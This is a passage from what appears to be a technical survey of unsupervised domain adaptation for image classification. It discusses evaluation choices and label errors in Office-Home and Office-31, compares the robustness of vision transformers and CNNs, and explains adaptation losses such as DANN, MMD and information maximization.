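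A stronger network raises the reference accuracy, but not to 100%. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, pretrained on 400 million web images with text, on labeled images from all four domains. It classified 86.2% of held-out images correctly. They call this an upper bound, but two methods in the same study reached 88.3% without training on the target domain, so the figure is better treated as a guide to how much target labels help than as a limit.

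### Choices that change the score

Two papers can report an "Office-Home average" for the same method but measure different quantities. One difference is whether the test images were also used for training. Scoring on the training images became a habit because Office-Home has no official split into training and test images. *UDA-Bench* (2024) calls the practice problematic and holds out 10% of each domain for testing. *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) holds out 30%, and Musgrave and colleagues held out 20%. Scores from these three studies are not strictly comparable either, since each leaves a different number of images for training.

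Holding out images also makes the score noisier. A tenth of Art is about 243 images. At 65% accuracy, a test of that size has a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with one point for the whole domain. The smallest Art class would have one or two test images.

Another choice is how to average within a domain. Let $n_c$ be the number of target images in class $c$, $k_c$ the number of those that the model labels correctly, and $C$ the number of classes. Then

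$$A_{\text{image}} = \frac{\sum_c k_c}{\sum_c n_c}, \qquad A_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_c \frac{k_c}{n_c}.$$

Office-Home results are usually reported as per-image accuracy, so doing badly on small classes lowers a model's score only slightly. Suppose a domain had just two classes, and a model got 72 of 90 chairs (80%) and 3 of 15 erasers (20%) right. Its per-image accuracy would be 71.4%, but its per-class accuracy, the average of the two class percentages, would be 50%.

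Musgrave and colleagues measured both effects with a ResNet-50. These are their Office-Home averages over all the methods that beat the source-only model:

| Scored on | Per image | Per class |
|---|---|---|
| Target images used in training | 67.9 | 66.7 |
| Held-out target images | 67.5 | 66.5 |

Per-class averaging lowers the Office-Home score by about a point, and also moving to held-out images brings the total drop to 1.4 points. That drop is small, but it is more than twice DAH's lead over DANN in 2017. The same corrections don't apply to other datasets. On Office-31, per-class averaging raised the score slightly, and moving to held-out images lowered it by 1.3 to 1.5 points.

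In ten-crop testing, the network classifies ten crops of each image instead of one central crop. The crops are the four corners, the center, and a mirror image of each. The average of the ten outputs determines the label. This tends to raise accuracy slightly, because an object cut off in one crop may be whole in another, but it takes ten times the computation. The gain is unrelated to adaptation, so comparing a ten-crop score with a single-crop score unfairly favors the ten-crop method.

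Researchers also differ in how they choose settings and checkpoints, and using the target labels to choose them (oracle selection) can matter more than any of the choices above. *Gradual Source Domain Expansion for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) always uses the final network after 5,000 training steps, so it doesn't select a checkpoint. It still scores Office-31 and Office-Home on the images used for adaptation, but uses separate test images and per-class accuracy for a third dataset. Evaluation conventions therefore seem to depend more on the dataset than on the research group.

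### Errors in the labels

All these scores assume that the target labels are right. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen (2021), in *Adaptiope*, audited the common adaptation datasets and looked hardest at Office-31, which 78% of the 14 recent papers they surveyed had used. Its three domains are product pictures from Amazon, photographs from a good camera (DSLR) and photographs from a webcam. Most of the trouble was in the Amazon pictures:

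- Some labels were plainly wrong, such as a laptop labeled as a backpack, and 71 images were exact duplicates.
- Many pictures showed several objects from the class list, for instance a monitor, keyboard and mouse together, but had only one label.
- Some classes meant different things in different domains. "Desk chair" covered only office chairs in the two camera domains, but a much wider range of seats in the Amazon domain. This is concept shift in the sense defined earlier.
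- Class sizes ran from 7 images to 100.
- Some product pictures showed the object in a real-life setting, which gives a model labeled examples of something close to the camera domains.

Ringwald and Stiefelhagen replaced 834 of the 2,817 Amazon images with new ones from the same store. They replaced 86.6% of the desktop computer images, some of which showed only mainboards, but only 2.1% of the calculator images. The 834 images include duplicates and cluttered scenes, so the total is not a count of wrong labels.

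The team then ran four adaptation methods on the old and new versions with a ResNet-50. When Amazon was the source domain, the results hardly changed, and some fell slightly. When Amazon was the target, the results rose sharply, and SymNet's accuracy on Webcam to Amazon rose from 72.0% to 89.2%. Average accuracy over the six pairs rose by 4.3 to 5.3 points for the adaptation methods and by 3.4 points for the source-only model.

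This asymmetry is good evidence for their explanation. A network can tolerate some wrong labels in training if most are right, but every wrong label in the test set can turn a correct answer into an error. Cleaning also removed cluttered scenes, however, so some of the gain may have come from easier pictures. Either way, the pictures and labels themselves caused much of the apparent failure to adapt to Amazon pictures. Cleaning also changed the ranking slightly, moving SymNet from 0.3 points behind RSDA-DANN, another of the methods, to 0.3 points ahead.

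Office-Home has been audited much less thoroughly. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen say it has similar problems and that some classes have only 15 images, but they did not clean the dataset or count its errors. Two later checks help a little.

Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *The Office-Home Dataset (cited by 600+ papers) contains hundreds of incorrect labels*, checked the dataset with error-finding software sold by Cleanlab. They report hundreds of wrong labels, including mix-ups between computers and laptops and between chairs and couches. Their post advertises the software and gives no exact count. If their report is accurate, roughly 1% to 6% of the images are mislabeled.

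Teterwak and colleagues used a network trained on images and text to score how well each image matched its class name, then inspected samples by hand. In Office-Home, 45% of the sampled images scoring between 0.05 and 0.10 had wrong labels, compared with 12% of those scoring between 0.15 and 0.20. They discarded all images scoring below 0.15, which removed 0.92% of Office-Home and 7.64% of the larger dataset DomainNet. Because some discarded images were correctly labeled and some mislabeled images scored above the cutoff, the 0.92% is not an error rate.

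So Office-Home is probably cleaner than Office-31's Amazon domain was, but nobody has repeated the cleaning experiment on it, and the effect of any errors on its scores is unknown. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) reported laptops in Office-31's backpack class. Yet *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* (2024), a paper about learning from noisy labels, describes both Office-31 and Office-Home as inherently clean and adds artificial errors to them.

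### Classes shared with ImageNet

Pretraining also complicates the score, because many Office-Home classes appear in ImageNet. *Domain Separation Networks* points out that ImageNet is in effect another source domain.

*One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (2013) found 16 of Office-31's 31 classes among ImageNet's 1,000. Twelve of those 16 are also in Office-Home: backpack, bottle, computer, desk lamp, file cabinet, keyboard, laptop, mouse, printer, ruler, speaker and trash can. The full overlap between Office-Home and ImageNet is larger, since it also includes classes that Office-31 lacks, such as hammer and screwdriver.

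ImageNet has about 1,200 labeled images for each of these classes, while Office-Home's Real-World domain averages 67. In a task such as Clipart to Real-World, the network may therefore have trained on far more labeled photographs of keyboards than clip art of them, even though the protocol treats photographs as the unlabeled domain. The ImageNet labels probably help most when the target domain is photographic. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen avoided ImageNet classes where they could when they built their own dataset, Adaptiope.

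### Office-Home and other benchmarks

Papers that report Office-Home often report one or more of the three other datasets below.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Tasks | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 3: Amazon, DSLR, Webcam | 31 | 4,110 | 6 | per-image accuracy, mean over pairs |
| Office-Home | 4: Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World | 65 | 15,588 | 12 | per-image accuracy, mean over pairs |
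| VisDA-2017 | 2: synthetic, real | 12 | 207,785 | 1 | per-class accuracy |
| DomainNet | 6: clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | 30 | per-image accuracy, mean over pairs |

Office-31 is the easiest of these benchmarks to saturate. Its DSLR and Webcam domains are so alike that Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's source-only model scored 96.3% in one direction and 99.1% in the other. That leaves almost no room for improvement on a third of the tasks.

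VisDA-2017 has one task, adapting from 152,397 renderings of 3D models to 55,388 real images. A separate test domain brings the full dataset to over 280,000 images. It has only 12 classes, most of them very different from one another, such as horses and airplanes. Some of its real images are also mislabeled, including trucks labeled as cars. When Ringwald and Stiefelhagen trained and scored a ResNet-101 on the real domain alone, it reached 95.8%, whereas it fitted the synthetic domain almost perfectly.

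DomainNet is the largest and has the most classes, but many papers use only part of it. *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (2023), for example, uses only the clipart and painting domains. A "DomainNet" score can therefore cover anywhere from two to thirty tasks.

Adaptiope has 123 classes, with 100 images per class in each of three domains: product pictures, real-life photographs and synthetic renderings. Because the classes are the same size, per-image and per-class accuracy are equal. The best of the four methods averaged 75.2% with a ResNet-50, but reached only 60.7% when adapting from synthetic images to real ones.

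## Are vision transformers more robust to domain shift than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers fine-tuned only on source labels are clearly more accurate than ResNet-50 on new domains. Most of that lead disappears when they are compared with newer CNNs of the same size, with the same pretraining data and a similar training recipe, though some remains on a few kinds of shift. Pretraining and other design changes that came with transformers explain more of the improvement than self-attention does.

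Source-only models are the right ones to compare because adapted scores would obscure the differences between architectures. Adaptation methods gain less on stronger backbones, as *UDA-Bench* and *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) each report for the kind of method they study.

### Networks of similar size

Kim and colleagues made the most useful comparison on Office-Home in their 2022 study of pretraining. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, fine-tuned each one on the Real-World photographs, and tested it on the other three domains. An appendix gives results for the other nine pairs of training and test domains for most of the networks. ConvNeXt, in the table below, is a 2022 CNN with many design choices taken from transformers.

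| Backbone | Parameters | Art | Clipart | Product | Mean of all twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23 million | 66.1 | 49.0 | 77.2 | 59.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 27 million | 67.4 | 48.7 | 77.9 | 62.4 |
| DeiT-S | 21 million | 70.0 | 51.3 | 81.2 | – |
| Swin-T | 27 million | 71.3 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 65.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 68.5 | 52.4 | 79.9 | 63.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49 million | 72.2 | 52.7 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
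| Swin-S | 48 million | 73.8 | 54.5 | 84.2 | 68.1 |

(The last column averages all twelve accuracies. The paper's own average leaves out the three pairs with Real-World as the source.)

When trained on photographs, Swin-T beats ResNet-50 by 5.2 points on Art and 3.9 on Product, but by only 0.4 on Clipart, the hardest of the three targets. That 0.4-point gap is smaller than the standard error of about 0.8 points for a test on 4,365 images, and ConvNeXt-T scores slightly below ResNet-50 on Clipart. After training on Art or Product instead, Swin-T beats ResNet-50 on Clipart by more than five points.

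Swin is level with or slightly ahead of ConvNeXt at every size. Over all twelve pairs, Swin-T leads ConvNeXt-T by 2.6 points, while Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S tie. That tie is unreliable because Swin-S scored only 56.5% from Product to Art, well below the 62.1% of the smaller Swin-T, which looks more like an unlucky training run or a poor learning rate than a property of the architecture. Without the three pairs that start from Product, Swin-S would lead ConvNeXt-S by about a point. With ImageNet-22K pretraining, Swin-B averages 80.9% against 79.7% for ConvNeXt-B, and Swin-L averages 83.4% against 82.6% for ConvNeXt-L.

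The gap is much wider on CUB, another dataset in the same study, where a network learns 200 bird species from photographs and then classifies paintings of them. DeiT-S scored 58.0% and Swin-T 52.0%, but ConvNeXt-T scored only 42.5%, about the same as ResNet-50's 42.3%. More pretraining data narrows the gap. Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 11.7 points when both are pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and by 5.1 with ImageNet-22K. On DomainNet, with photographs as the source, Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S are level again at about 36%. Kim and colleagues suggest that CNNs and transformers may be robust to different kinds of shift. These numbers fit that explanation, but one dataset of bird paintings is weak evidence for it. They also chose the smaller networks' learning rates on CUB by target accuracy, which is a form of oracle selection.

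### Absolute and relative drop

Target accuracy alone doesn't separate robustness from general ability. A network that is better at recognizing objects will usually score higher on the target even if it loses just as much in the move from one domain to the other. Researchers therefore also report the drop. Let $a_S$ be a source-only model's accuracy on held-out source images and $a_T$ its accuracy on the target. Then

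$$\text{absolute drop} = a_S - a_T, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{a_S - a_T}{a_S}.$$

The absolute drop is in percentage points. The relative drop is the share of its source accuracy that the model loses. *UDA-Bench* reports both for five backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K, with between 22 and 30 million parameters. These are its results for Art to Product:

| Backbone | Accuracy on Art | Accuracy on Product | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
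|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.10 | 53.33 | 6.77 | 11.3% |
| DeiT III-S | 71.76 | 67.18 | 4.58 | 6.4% |
| ResMLP-S | 69.69 | 65.90 | 3.79 | 5.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 74.72 | 70.77 | 3.95 | 5.3% |
| Swin V2-T | 76.17 | 72.56 | 3.61 | 4.7% |

DeiT III and Swin V2 are later versions of DeiT and Swin. ResMLP mixes information between patches with linear layers instead of self-attention or ordinary convolutions.

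The two measures usually agree, but they can rank networks differently. In this table, ResMLP-S loses fewer points than ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T loses a smaller share of its accuracy. The same study's test on birds, from photographs to drawings, gives a clearer example. ResNet-50 falls from 81.00% to 52.60%, an absolute drop of 28.40 points and a relative drop of about 35%. Swin V2-T falls from 87.75% to 58.90%, a drop of 28.85 points, or about 33%. ResNet-50 is therefore more robust by absolute drop, and Swin by relative drop. The measures disagree whenever the network with higher source accuracy also has the larger absolute drop, but its drop is larger by a smaller factor than its source accuracy. Here Swin's drop is 1.6% larger and its source accuracy 8.3% larger.

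Neither measure is obviously the right one. Someone choosing a network to classify drawings of birds would take Swin, which gets six more drawings in every hundred right, regardless of which network has the smaller drop. A drop also shrinks if a network gets worse on the source domain, and it depends on how hard the two domains are. Product pictures are easier to classify than Art, which probably explains why all the drops in the table are modest.

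The drops are also noisy, because *UDA-Bench* holds out only about 243 Art images and 444 Product images for testing. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For ResNet-50 this gives standard errors of 3.1 points on Art and 2.4 on Product. The drop is a difference between two accuracies measured on separate images, so its standard error is $\sqrt{3.1^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 3.9$ points. The same calculation for Swin gives about 3.5. The measured drops, 6.77 and 3.61, differ by 3.2 points.

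The standard error of that last figure, the difference in drops, depends on how often the two networks misclassify the same images. It is about 5.2 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and about 3.0 if Swin is right on every image that ResNet-50 gets right. Even at 3.0, the difference is only about one standard error, so the Art to Product results don't establish that Swin loses less accuracy. The difference in target accuracy, 19.2 points, has a standard error of at most 3.2 and is too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

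Apart from the sampling problem, that 19-point lead is much larger than the 4.4 points Kim and colleagues found when they tested nearly the same two networks on the same pair. They measured 64.4% for ResNet-50 and 68.8% for the original Swin-T. Most of the difference comes from the ResNet-50 score, which is 11 points lower in *UDA-Bench*. Kim and colleagues tuned the optimizer and learning rate for each network. *UDA-Bench* used a single optimizer and initial learning rate for all of them, which favors the networks those settings happen to suit. It also gave Swin slightly larger image crops because of its input size, and stopped training when test accuracy was best.

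Differences in training can also widen the gap. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Both Domain-specific and Invariant Knowledge via a Win-win Transformer*, report source-only averages over the twelve Office-Home pairs of 69.1% for DeiT-S and 59.4% for ResNet-50. They trained their transformers with DeiT-style augmentation, which distorts and partly erases the training images, and found it very helpful. The ResNet-50 result probably comes from ordinary training. On the three pairs with Real-World as the source, their DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 8.0 points, compared with 3.4 in Kim and colleagues' study, where both networks had the same augmentation.

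### Self-attention, recipe or pretraining

The usual explanation for the transformers' lead is that self-attention relates distant parts of an image from the first layer, and so favors an object's shape over local texture. Early support for this came from uneven comparisons, often between a ResNet-50 and the much larger ViT-B. For a fairer comparison, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The two models reached nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, and the team then tried to close the remaining gap on shifted images by changing how they trained the ResNet.

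The three tests of shift were ImageNet-A, which contains difficult natural photographs; Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces each image's texture but keeps its overall shape; and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather and similar corruptions. The ImageNet-C score measures error, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 57.9 |
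| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained to imitate DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 54.2 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 48.0 |

The best recipe closed roughly a third to a half of the gap, depending on the test. Training a ResNet-50 to imitate a DeiT-S closed less. When the roles were reversed, the DeiT-S scored 10.9% on ImageNet-A, more than twice the 4.5% of the ResNet-50 it was trained to imitate. Bai and colleagues also put transformer blocks on top of a small ResNet. This hybrid was more robust than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet but less robust than DeiT-S. They concluded that the architecture mattered most, particularly its "self-attention-like" part.

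The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. DeiT differs from ResNet-50 in much besides attention, including its activation function, its normalization and how it first divides up the image. The hybrid still began with the ResNet's convolutional layers, but its transformer blocks had their own activation function and normalization as well as attention, so its gain can't be attributed to attention alone. ImageNet-A is also biased against ResNet-50, because Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built it from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The gap on that test also depends on the length of training and the size of the ResNet. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S scored 19.2% against 17.6% for a ResNet-101 with twice the parameters and about the same ImageNet accuracy. DeiT-S still led by 3.2 points on Stylized-ImageNet.

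ConvNeXt separated the effect of attention from that of the other components and training methods used in transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues modernized a ResNet with those components and methods but kept convolutions throughout. They reported that the resulting network could match or beat transformers, including under distribution shift. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) made a similar case, directly disputing Bai and colleagues. Its baseline CNNs had better ImageNet accuracy than before but were still less robust than DeiT. After further changes to the architecture, again without attention, CNNs could outperform transformers on shifted images.

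Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared the strongest available vision transformers and convolutional networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set of ordinary images.

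| Backbone | Parameters | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 62.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 | 75.4 |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 59.6 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 74.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 million | 64.6 | 50.1 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 64.2 | 48.9 | 59.5 | 76.7 |

At the base size, ConvNeXt scores higher on all four benchmarks. At the large size, it leads by small margins on three and trails on ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner. They used each family's own best training recipe and criticized Bai and colleagues for weakening DeiT by cutting its training short, although the 300-epoch runs partly answer that complaint. Their own results are sensitive to image preprocessing. In an appendix on the subject, one older CNN's ImageNet-A score went from 11.0% to 26.9%, so gaps of two or three points between networks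 deserve little weight.

The study also tested whether attention keeps a network from relying on easy but fragile cues. The researchers joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with both halves predicting the label, and fine-tuned the networks on the combined pictures. For nearly all the CNNs and transformers, accuracy stayed at about 100% when the photographs were scrambled but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digits were scrambled. The transformers, like the CNNs, had learned the easy digits and ignored the harder photographs. In a separate test, swapping in backgrounds from other classes lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, 4.3 for ViT-B/16 and 4.5 for Swin-B.

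The Art to Product results support the same conclusion. ResMLP-S, which has no attention, scored within 1.3 points of DeiT III-S and far above ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T scored higher than both ResMLP-S and DeiT III-S. Self-attention therefore can't be what these four newer networks have in common that ResNet-50 lacks.

### Self-supervised backbones

The cleanest recent comparison of the two architectures comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without labels. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters trained this way, and a set of smaller networks trained to reproduce its features. The smaller networks include both ViTs and ConvNeXts, so both architectures learned from the same model.

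The base models are similar in size, with 86 million parameters for ViT-B and 89 million for ConvNeXt-B. With input images of 512 by 512 pixels, ConvNeXt-B is slightly better on the renditions in ImageNet-R (78.2% against 76.7%), while ViT-B is slightly better on ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings (64.1% against 61.3%). Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is the same to within 0.1 points.

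Similar parameter counts are not enough to make two models "matched", as Pinto and colleagues had argued. ViT-B needs 216 billion operations per image at this resolution and ConvNeXt-B needs 81 billion, so a comparison at equal compute would favor the CNN. The ViT students also share their teacher's architecture, which may make the teacher easier for them to copy. ViT-L beats ConvNeXt-L by 5.7 points on ImageNet-R and 9.6 on ObjectNet, but it has about 50% more parameters.

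Changing the pretraining has a much larger effect on renditions. At 256 by 256 pixels, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained with ImageNet-22K labels scores 57.3% on ImageNet-R, and the DINOv3 version of the same architecture scores 77.2%. The DINOv3 version is slightly worse on ordinary ImageNet images, at 88.5% against 89.3%, so the gain isn't due to better recognition in general. On ObjectNet the gain is only 2.6 points. Among transformers, ViT-B improves from 68.4% with DINOv2, the previous generation, to 76.7% with DINOv3 on ImageNet-R, and from 57.3% to 64.1% on ObjectNet. These comparisons change the data, the training objective and the teacher together, so they don't show which is responsible.

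*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on image changes such as snow and cartoon style at increasing strength, also holds the data fixed. A ViT-B was more robust when pretrained on ImageNet-21K than when trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning on labels improved robustness further with the same data and model size.

Self-supervised pretraining instead lowered accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiments on Office-Home. With Real-World as the source, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K with labels averaged 64.1% on the other three domains, while versions pretrained with three self-supervised methods averaged between 53.7% and 56.6%. The results probably conflict because the self-supervised networks went straight from unlabeled ImageNet images to a few thousand labeled Office-Home photographs, without first training on ImageNet's labels, many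 of which name the same objects. The methods were also several years older than DINOv3.

### Which claims survive

When a transformer and a ResNet-50 are matched in size and pretraining images, the transformer still does better on some benchmarks, but on Office-Home its advantage depends on the pretraining method. Kim and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S that were both pretrained on ImageNet-1K with DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and one of the self-supervised methods they tried. The two were about even on Office-Home, at 56.6% and 56.3%. The ViT-S was far ahead on the bird paintings, 57.9% to 37.2%, and led by 7.5 points on animal photographs from camera traps in new places. So the transformer's advantage on birds doesn't come from pretraining labels or the number of parameters.

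The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that transformers as a class are more robust than CNNs. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well many networks trained only on ImageNet-1K recognize objects broken up into dots or line segments. CNNs averaged 32.5% and ViTs 31.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) does find transformers more robust as a group, but also finds that the best CNNs can match them and that the number of parameters doesn't predict robustness. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) also favors transformers among CLIP models, but doesn't control for model size. Swin's small, fairly steady lead over ConvNeXt on Office-Home may be real, but it is smaller than the gain from using a larger version of either network.

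Pretraining data is the best-supported explanation for differences in robustness. In Kim and colleagues' tests with Real-World as the source, DeiT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B all scored 54.7% on Clipart when pretrained on ImageNet-1K. With ImageNet-22K, Swin-B reached 69.1% and ConvNeXt-B 68.0%, gains of more than 13 points each. But more data doesn't help every architecture equally, since a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K reached only 57.4%.

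No single kind of pretraining is best for every target. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compared DINOv3 with supervised ImageNet pretraining on convolutional backbones. After full fine-tuning on labeled images, DINOv3 was better for ordinary color images and worse for X-rays, and ConvNeXt beat ResNet-50 with either kind of pretraining. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae (2026) searched 116 models for a statistic of the weights that would predict robustness. The relationship between the statistic and robustness reversed between architecture families and was stable only within one combination of architecture and pretraining strategy, which suggests that ranking architectures separately from their pretraining is a mistake.

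All of these scores depend heavily on pretraining. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports results on Office-Home for networks trained from scratch. On six transfer tasks, a baseline trained only on source labels scored between 4.4% and 16.4%, and a ViT-B scored between 3.1% and 14.3%. Neither kind of network performs well on a new domain when trained on only a few thousand images without pretraining.

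## How do adaptation methods use unlabeled images, and what do transformers add?

Adaptation methods add a second loss, which needs no target labels, to the ordinary classification loss on source labels. The second loss either makes source and target features more alike or trains the model on its own predictions for the target images. With vision transformers, a method can also modify the patch tokens and attention weights. In papers that test changes to the attention weights separately, those changes raise the Office-Home average by about one point at most. Mixing the patch tokens of different images has a larger reported effect, 6.9 points in one method.

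The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the second loss counts. With $\gamma = 0$ the result is a source-only model. Most methods, including those for transformers, build $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}}$ out of four ingredients: adversarial alignment, distance matching, information maximization and pseudo-labeling.

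### Making the features alike

Adversarial alignment trains the backbone against a domain discriminator. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced the standard version in 2015, and it became known as DANN. The discriminator $D$ is a small network that receives a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs the probability that the image came from the source. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\bigl[\log D(\phi(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - D(\phi(x))\bigr)\bigr].$$

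Training changes the discriminator's weights to lower $\mathcal{L}_D$ and the backbone's weights to raise it. A gradient reversal layer between the two makes this possible in a single backward pass. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\gamma$ in the backward pass, so the backbone's update makes the domains harder to tell apart instead of easier. The classification loss keeps the features useful for recognizing source objects.

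For the best possible discriminator, $\mathcal{L}_D$ equals $2\log 2$ minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions. Raising $\mathcal{L}_D$ therefore shrinks the distance used in Zhao and colleagues' theorem, so the theorem's caveat about class proportions applies.

Li and Wu (2024), in *Vision Transformer-Based Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, ran DANN on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They phased the adversarial term in with

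$$\gamma(p) = \frac{1 - e^{-10p}}{1 + e^{-10p}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. The network averaged 74.5% on Office-Home. A variant called CDAN, which gives the discriminator the class predictions along with the features, averaged 79.0%. With the predictions as input, the discriminator can detect that "mug" features differ between the domains even when the overall distributions match, so the backbone has a reason to align the classes one by one. But the predictions for target images may be wrong, and then the classes it aligns are the wrong ones.

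Plain adversarial alignment can also reduce accuracy on tasks where the source-only model already does well. In *TVT*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) put a discriminator on the class token of a ViT-B/16 and compared the result with a source-only model. Average accuracy on Office-Home rose from 78.74% to 80.30%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 to 8.2 points on the three tasks with Clipart as the target, but it fell on five of the twelve tasks, all with Product or Real-World as the target. The largest drop was on Art to Product, from 84.28% to 80.67%. When adaptation makes a model less accurate, as it did on these five tasks, the effect is called negative transfer.

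Distance matching has the same goal but replaces the discriminator with a formula. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Choose a kernel $k(a, b)$, a function that is large when two feature vectors are similar. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(s, s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t, t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s, t)],$$

where $s, s'$ are features of random source images and $t, t'$ of random target images. If the domains match, an image is on average as similar to images from the other domain as to images from its own, and the terms cancel.

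The kernel determines which differences between source and target features the MMD measures. Suppose each feature is a single number, half the source features are $-1$ and half are $1$, and all target features are $0$. With the kernel $k(a,b) = ab$, the MMD is zero because this kernel compares only the means. With $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared MMD is $0.57 + 1 - 1.21 \approx 0.35$, so the loss reflects the difference. If this bell-shaped kernel is much too wide, it behaves almost like the first kernel, and if it is much too narrow, it assigns almost no similarity to any two different images. For this reason, DAN (2015) combines kernels of several widths. Its successor, JAN (2017), compares the features of several layers jointly.

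MMD avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but like DANN it ignores classes, so it can match source mugs to target buckets. Yang and colleagues list Office-Home averages with a ResNet-50 of 56.3% for DAN, 57.6% for DANN and 58.3% for JAN. All three are at least 10 points above their source-only figure of 46.1%, but below the 59.4% that Ma and colleagues list for a source-only ResNet-50.

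### Learning from the model's own predictions

Information maximization rewards predictions on the target that are individually confident and collectively varied. Let $p_j$ be the vector of class probabilities for target image $j$, $\bar{p}$ the average of these vectors over $n$ images, and $H$ the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even spread. Training maximizes

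$$\mathcal{I} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H(p_j).$$

Take three target images and two classes, "mug" and "bucket". Entropies are in bits.

| Probability of "mug" for the three images | $H(\bar{p})$ | Mean of $H(p_j)$ | $\mathcal{I}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

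Training moves the model from the first row toward the second. Without the term $H(\bar{p})$, the fourth row would be as good as the second, and the model could minimize the loss by classifying every image as a mug.

The third row reverses every answer in the second row and scores the same. The loss depends only on how the predictions divide up the images, so the right names have to come from the source labels. The loss also doesn't account for the true number of mugs. If all three images are mugs, the correct answer scores 0 and a wrong split scores 0.92.

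The gradient likewise moves an image's prediction toward "mug" if its probability of "mug" is above the average over all images (0.6 in the first row), and toward "bucket" if it is below. An image at 0.55, which the model currently classifies as a mug, would therefore drift toward "bucket".

Information maximization pushes a model toward predicting equal class sizes, which is a mild problem on Office-Home because its classes are fairly similar in size. In *Safe Self-Refinement for Transformer-based Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2022) added it to an adversarial ViT-B/16 and raised Office-Home accuracy from 81.05% to 83.23%. On VisDA-2017 the same addition lowered accuracy by 1.2 points overall and from 57.1% to 47.3% on cars. Cars are the largest class among VisDA's real images, so the push toward equal class sizes is a plausible cause, although Sun and colleagues did not test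 it.

Pseudo-labeling goes a step further and treats the model's prediction $\hat{y}_j$ for a target image as its label:

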